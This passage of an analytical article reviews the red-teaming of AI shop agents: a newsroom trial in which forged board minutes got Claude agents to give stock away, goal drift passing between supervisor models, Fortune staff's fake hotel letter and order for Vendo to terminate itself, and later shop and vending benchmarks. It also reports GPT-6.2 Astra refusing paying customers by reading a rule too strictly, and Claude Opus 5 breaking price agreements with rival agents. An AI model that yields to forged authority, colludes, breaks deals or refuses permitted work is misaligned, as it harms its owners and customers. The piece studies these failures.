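A supervisor model from another company might not have fixed this, because one model can pick up another's weakness from the text it reads. Menon and colleagues had various models take over the investment fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same pressure on their own, but they adopted the drift of GPT-4o mini, even though all three models came from different companies. The reasoning variant of Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but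 struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

Arike and colleagues had seen a weaker effect with older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs of their harder tests, but it sometimes drifted when it continued from GPT-4o mini's work.

A different supervisor could therefore have helped if Anthropic had chosen one that resisted this effect, but choosing a model from another company would not have guaranteed that. The experiments also differ from the newsroom trial. Their models continued another model's work as if it were their own, whereas Seymour Cash read Claudius's words as messages from a subordinate, which may be easier to reject.

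### Two versions with one run each

The newsroom trial can't show which of these explanations is right, because too much changed between the first version and the second. Anthropic replaced the model, added a supervisor and loosened the spending rule. By then, Long had also spent hours learning how Claudius reacted, so the second version probably faced better attacks. Even if each of these four factors had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations, and the newsroom tried two, once each, with no comparison group.

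Several explanations fit these events. The second version may have refused discounts at first because its context window was nearly empty, because its model was less inclined to please people, or because Seymour Cash was supervising it. It may have given way later because the context window had filled up again, because the agents were still inclined to please people, or because the supervisor had the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

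A single run is weak evidence even about one version. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs with the same settings, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. If the newsroom had repeated its second version five times, Long's papers might have failed in some of those runs.

### Separating a full window from helpfulness

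A small experiment outside a newsroom could distinguish between the two explanations that Anthropic and Andon Labs stress most in their statements. Researchers would give forged board minutes to many copies of the same agent and vary two things.

Half of the copies would start with an almost empty context window. The other half would start with one full of routine shop business, such as deliveries and sales, but no haggling or giveaways, which could teach the agent to give in. In each half, some copies would get meeting minutes with an order to make everything free, and the rest would get minutes with an order to close the shop for a week. Both orders would cost the shop money, but only free goods would please the customers.

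| Situation | If a full window is the cause | If a wish to please customers is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Empty window, free goods | Mostly refuses | Mostly gives way |
| Empty window, shop closes | Mostly refuses | Mostly refuses |
| Full window, free goods | Mostly gives way | Mostly gives way |
| Full window, shop closes | Mostly gives way | Mostly refuses |

About 40 copies in each situation would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 50% one. The newsroom trial offers at most one comparable case, in the third row, where both explanations predict the same result. If the agent gave way in all four situations, neither explanation would be adequate, and the likelier cause would be the simple obedience to users that Menon and colleagues observed in Sonnet 4.5.

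## How Anthropic judged the trial and how that judgement has held up

Joanna Stern wrote in The Wall Street Journal that she saw the trial as a complete disaster, but Logan Graham of Anthropic disagreed. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen" and treated everything that broke as something to fix. He told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. He expected that Claudius, or a model like it, would probably be able to make its owner a lot of money one day.

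The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Stern was judging a shop that gave away its stock, while Graham was judging a test that exposed weaknesses. Treating the trial as a test also makes Graham's verdict hard to prove wrong. Anthropic learned what to repair when Claudius failed, but it could also have announced a robust agent if Claudius had held out for three weeks. Only Graham's comparison with earlier models and his forecast about money could turn out to be false.

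The trial offers a little evidence on the comparison because its first version ran on an older model. The newer agents did better, holding out longer and at first suspecting Long's board papers. But both versions eventually gave everything away, and the second also had a supervisor, so Graham's word "enormous" seems generous. He may have been thinking of models older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the newsroom didn't try any of those.

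Stern wasn't entirely dismissive either. She thought people were closer to accepting AI colleagues than to earning money from them, because Claudius had become an "oddly real presence" in the Slack channel. The newsroom kept the betta fish after Andon Labs shut Claudius down. At the shutdown, Claudius said its biggest dream was to prove that a digital agent could build something meaningful with humans.

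### The newsroom in Anthropic's report

Anthropic mentions the trial near the end of its report, after describing how its office shops recovered and what still went wrong there. The company says Claudius had become much better at good-faith business, meaning it reliably found products, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. But Claudius was still eager to please, which made it an easy target for staff who set out to trick it. Anthropic concludes that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide.

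That conclusion fits the newsroom well, although Anthropic supports it mainly with stories from its own offices, such as the onion contract and the election of Big Mihir. The passage on the Journal adds no findings and doesn't mention the PlayStation, the forged papers or any loss. Someone reading only this report would not learn that the second version failed in the newsroom, even though it had the same kind of supervisor as the improved office shops and ran on the latest model they used.

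In its report, Anthropic jokes that a cynic might object to opening new branches of a business that can't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. It also says the agents still needed a lot of human support, partly to get them out of trouble with customers. Even so, it describes agents as "on the cusp" of being able to run a business by themselves, which is close to Graham's forecast and equally vague about the date.

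Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit chart includes the newsroom's losses. According to its caption, the chart combines all locations, which would include the Journal if taken literally. But in its report, Anthropic counts only the three cities with office shops as locations, so it more likely left the newsroom out.

A rough calculation suggests the answer could matter. Seymour Cash once praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of the target, which puts the target at about $197 a day, or $983 over five days. At the 50% margin Seymour Cash demanded, about $491 of that would be left after paying for the goods. A newsroom loss of $1,000 would therefore cancel about two weeks of profit at one shop that exactly met its targets. These are targets rather than results, and the chart combines several shops, but a loss of that size could plausibly have turned a good week into a bad one. Anthropic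 says only that negative weeks were "largely" eliminated, so a few may have remained.

### Was it an advertisement?

Some readers argued online that the trial was publicity and its outcome was predictable. People have been successfully talking chatbots into revealing secrets for years, they reasoned, so Anthropic's engineers can't have expected Claudius to resist a newsroom of journalists. In their view, the company got a story that made Claude seem goofy and lovable, and the Journal got a popular column. A subtler objection was that readers who laugh at Claude's shopkeeping tacitly accept that it is good at other things. Another reader suspected that admitting failure now would make a later announcement of success more believable.

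The obvious reply is that Anthropic published its agents' failures and let a newspaper publish more of them. It couldn't choose which chats Stern printed or stop her from calling the trial a disaster, and it referred readers to her column in its own report. If Anthropic had wanted only an advertisement, it could have found friendlier testers.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trial was staged, but a weaker one if the suspicion is that it was marketing, since an amusing failure that costs several hundred dollars does a company little harm. Anthropic also had more influence than its phrase about an environment "we didn't control" suggests. It proposed the trial, supplied the agents, and published its report on the same day as the column, probably not by coincidence.

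The result was also only partly predictable. Anyone could have guessed that 70 reporters would get some free snacks, but it was much harder to foresee that the agents would identify a forgery, work out how to check it and then give in anyway. Even a test with a predictable result can show how a system fails, which its engineers need to know before they can fix it.

The objection came back in 2026, when Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose except to market the startup, and admitted that covering it served the company's interests. Whatever Andon Labs' motives, its projects that year provide most of the evidence on whether Graham was right about the money.

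### Shops with ordinary customers

This evidence is limited because most of what followed tested whether an agent can profit from customers who ask for a product and pay for it. The newsroom tested whether an agent would hand everything over to someone with forged board papers, and a profitable agent could still do that.

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, and by August had decided to fire an employee. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the shop as a controlled experiment, and AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna* says the company didn't expect to make money from it. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was running at a loss, though its employees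 were content.

Luna's customers are members of the public. Some may have tried to trick it, but nobody invited them to, whereas Anthropic had invited the reporters to try. The loss doesn't support Graham's forecast, but it is at most weak evidence against it, because a company that plans for a loss may accept costs that a normal shop would avoid.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini rather than Claude, so the café tests Graham's forecast only if "a model like it" is read broadly. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that much of the spending was on setup. Mona had arranged electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating, but it had also ordered 3,000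 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no item on the menu used.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, saying Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of it. This explanation fits the café better than the newsroom, because Claudius's mistakes mostly pleased the newsroom customers, whereas no café customer had any use for the gloves.

The café hadn't recovered by the autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model's fees match or exceed the takings. With so few sales, dishonest customers can hardly be the main problem. The café would need many more customers even if all of them were honest.

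The newest result comes even closer to Graham's forecast, because it involves a current Claude model and real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Make Me a Million-Bench, a test Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
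|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by hardly trading. It turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but it spent more on advertising than its sales could support. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. All 12 buyers across the three models came through Google's adverts, and Faisal reports no attempts to cheat the agents.

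A year after the newsroom trial, one of the best available Claude models still lost money, even though no one was trying to steal from it. These losses can't refute Graham, because three days is a short time to build a business and his "one day" set no deadline.

The most favourable testimony is about the original vending machine at Anthropic's office. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that within six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He estimated that AI could fully replace people in a vending machine business immediately, in a company like Walmart in two years and in health care in five. The article includes no financial accounts to support this, and Petersson sells the technology. His customers at Anthropic had also lost interest in tricking the agent by late 2025, so the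 machine may well have made money without becoming any harder to cheat.

### Simulated vending businesses

Simulations are easier to repeat than real shops and allow a fairer comparison between models. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to its original simulation, an agent runs one vending machine for a simulated year. The score is the agent's money at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in its description, *Vending-Bench 2*, that the new version adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, and according to Epoch AI, even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. This seems to conflict with Petersson's remark that humans couldn't do much better, though he was talking about a real machine in a friendly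 office.

Vending-Bench 2 therefore includes some people who try to take advantage of the agent, but they are mainly suppliers. A refund demand is a little closer to what happened in the newsroom, though still a much narrower threat than a colleague who can spend hours making up a Soviet history for the shop.

In another Vending-Bench test, the agents themselves did much of the cheating. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

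Claudius had been too willing to please its customers, whereas Opus 5 made the most money and was the least reliable in its dealings with rivals. These are different models in different settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that training made Claude greedier. If Graham's money-making agent arrives, its profits alone won't show whether Anthropic has fixed what went wrong in the newsroom, because an agent could be ruthless towards competitors and still believe a forged letter from a customer.

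*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a larger job, running 20 vending machines and one shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and chose among 1,372 products. Orders took three days to arrive, and sending someone to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The final score was cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock. For comparison, the researchers wrote a conventional program that set stock levels from the previous 30 days of sales, restocked weekly and tested small price changes.

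| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Gain as a share of the conventional program's gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 158% |
| Conventional program | 211 | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 30% |

All 15 runs by language models made money, which supports the modest claim that such agents can now run a profitable vending business in a simulation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled its starting capital. It wasted very little stock and came closest to the best prices for what it had on sale, but it chose a poor range of products and left a given machine empty on about a quarter of the days.

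AutoVend's customers are a formula, so they never try to cheat, and they can't write to the agent or show it a PDF. Shi and colleagues fitted much of the formula to six months of sales records from real machines, but they had to assume how strongly buyers respond to prices. If an agent charges 10% more than the usual price for a product, its appeal falls by 20% to 28%, depending on the location.

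The conventional program out-earned four of the five models. Because it doesn't read messages, Long couldn't have talked it into anything, but it also couldn't have taken Stern's request for beef sticks. The newsroom shop needed an agent that could understand customers without letting them set its prices. AutoVend's customers are silent, so the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to persuasion and can't show whether such an agent exists.

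### Fortune's journalists and the hotel letter

Vendo was the only agent in these later projects that journalists tried to break. Fortune's staff tested it before the magazine's conference in Arizona in June 2026. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* says Andon Labs' technology is "powered by Claude", so Vendo probably ran on Claude, although the company also uses other models, as it did for Mona.

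At first sight, Vendo did much better than Claudius. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. This is the closest public parallel to Long's board papers, and it suggests that fake proof of authority no longer works as easily.

But Lichtenberg doesn't say what the letter asked for. He describes it straight after Vendo's refusals of firearms and marijuana, and Petersson said he was relieved because it shouldn't be that easy to get illegal goods from an AI. If the letter asked for something similar, Vendo could have refused because of the goods without doubting the letter. Claudius had also turned down sensitive requests in San Francisco while giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. A forged letter asking for free crisps would have been a harder test.

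Vendo also refused when a staff member told it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Similar firmness would have helped the newsroom shop when Long announced that the board had suspended Seymour Cash. But the refusal is reassuring only if Vendo would have obeyed the same order from Andon Labs, and the article doesn't say whether anyone tested this.

The article reports no haggling and no profit or loss for Vendo. Vendo's job was to obtain supplies by a deadline, so the journalists may have had no chance to talk its prices down to zero. The article also doesn't describe anyone persisting for hours, as Long did.
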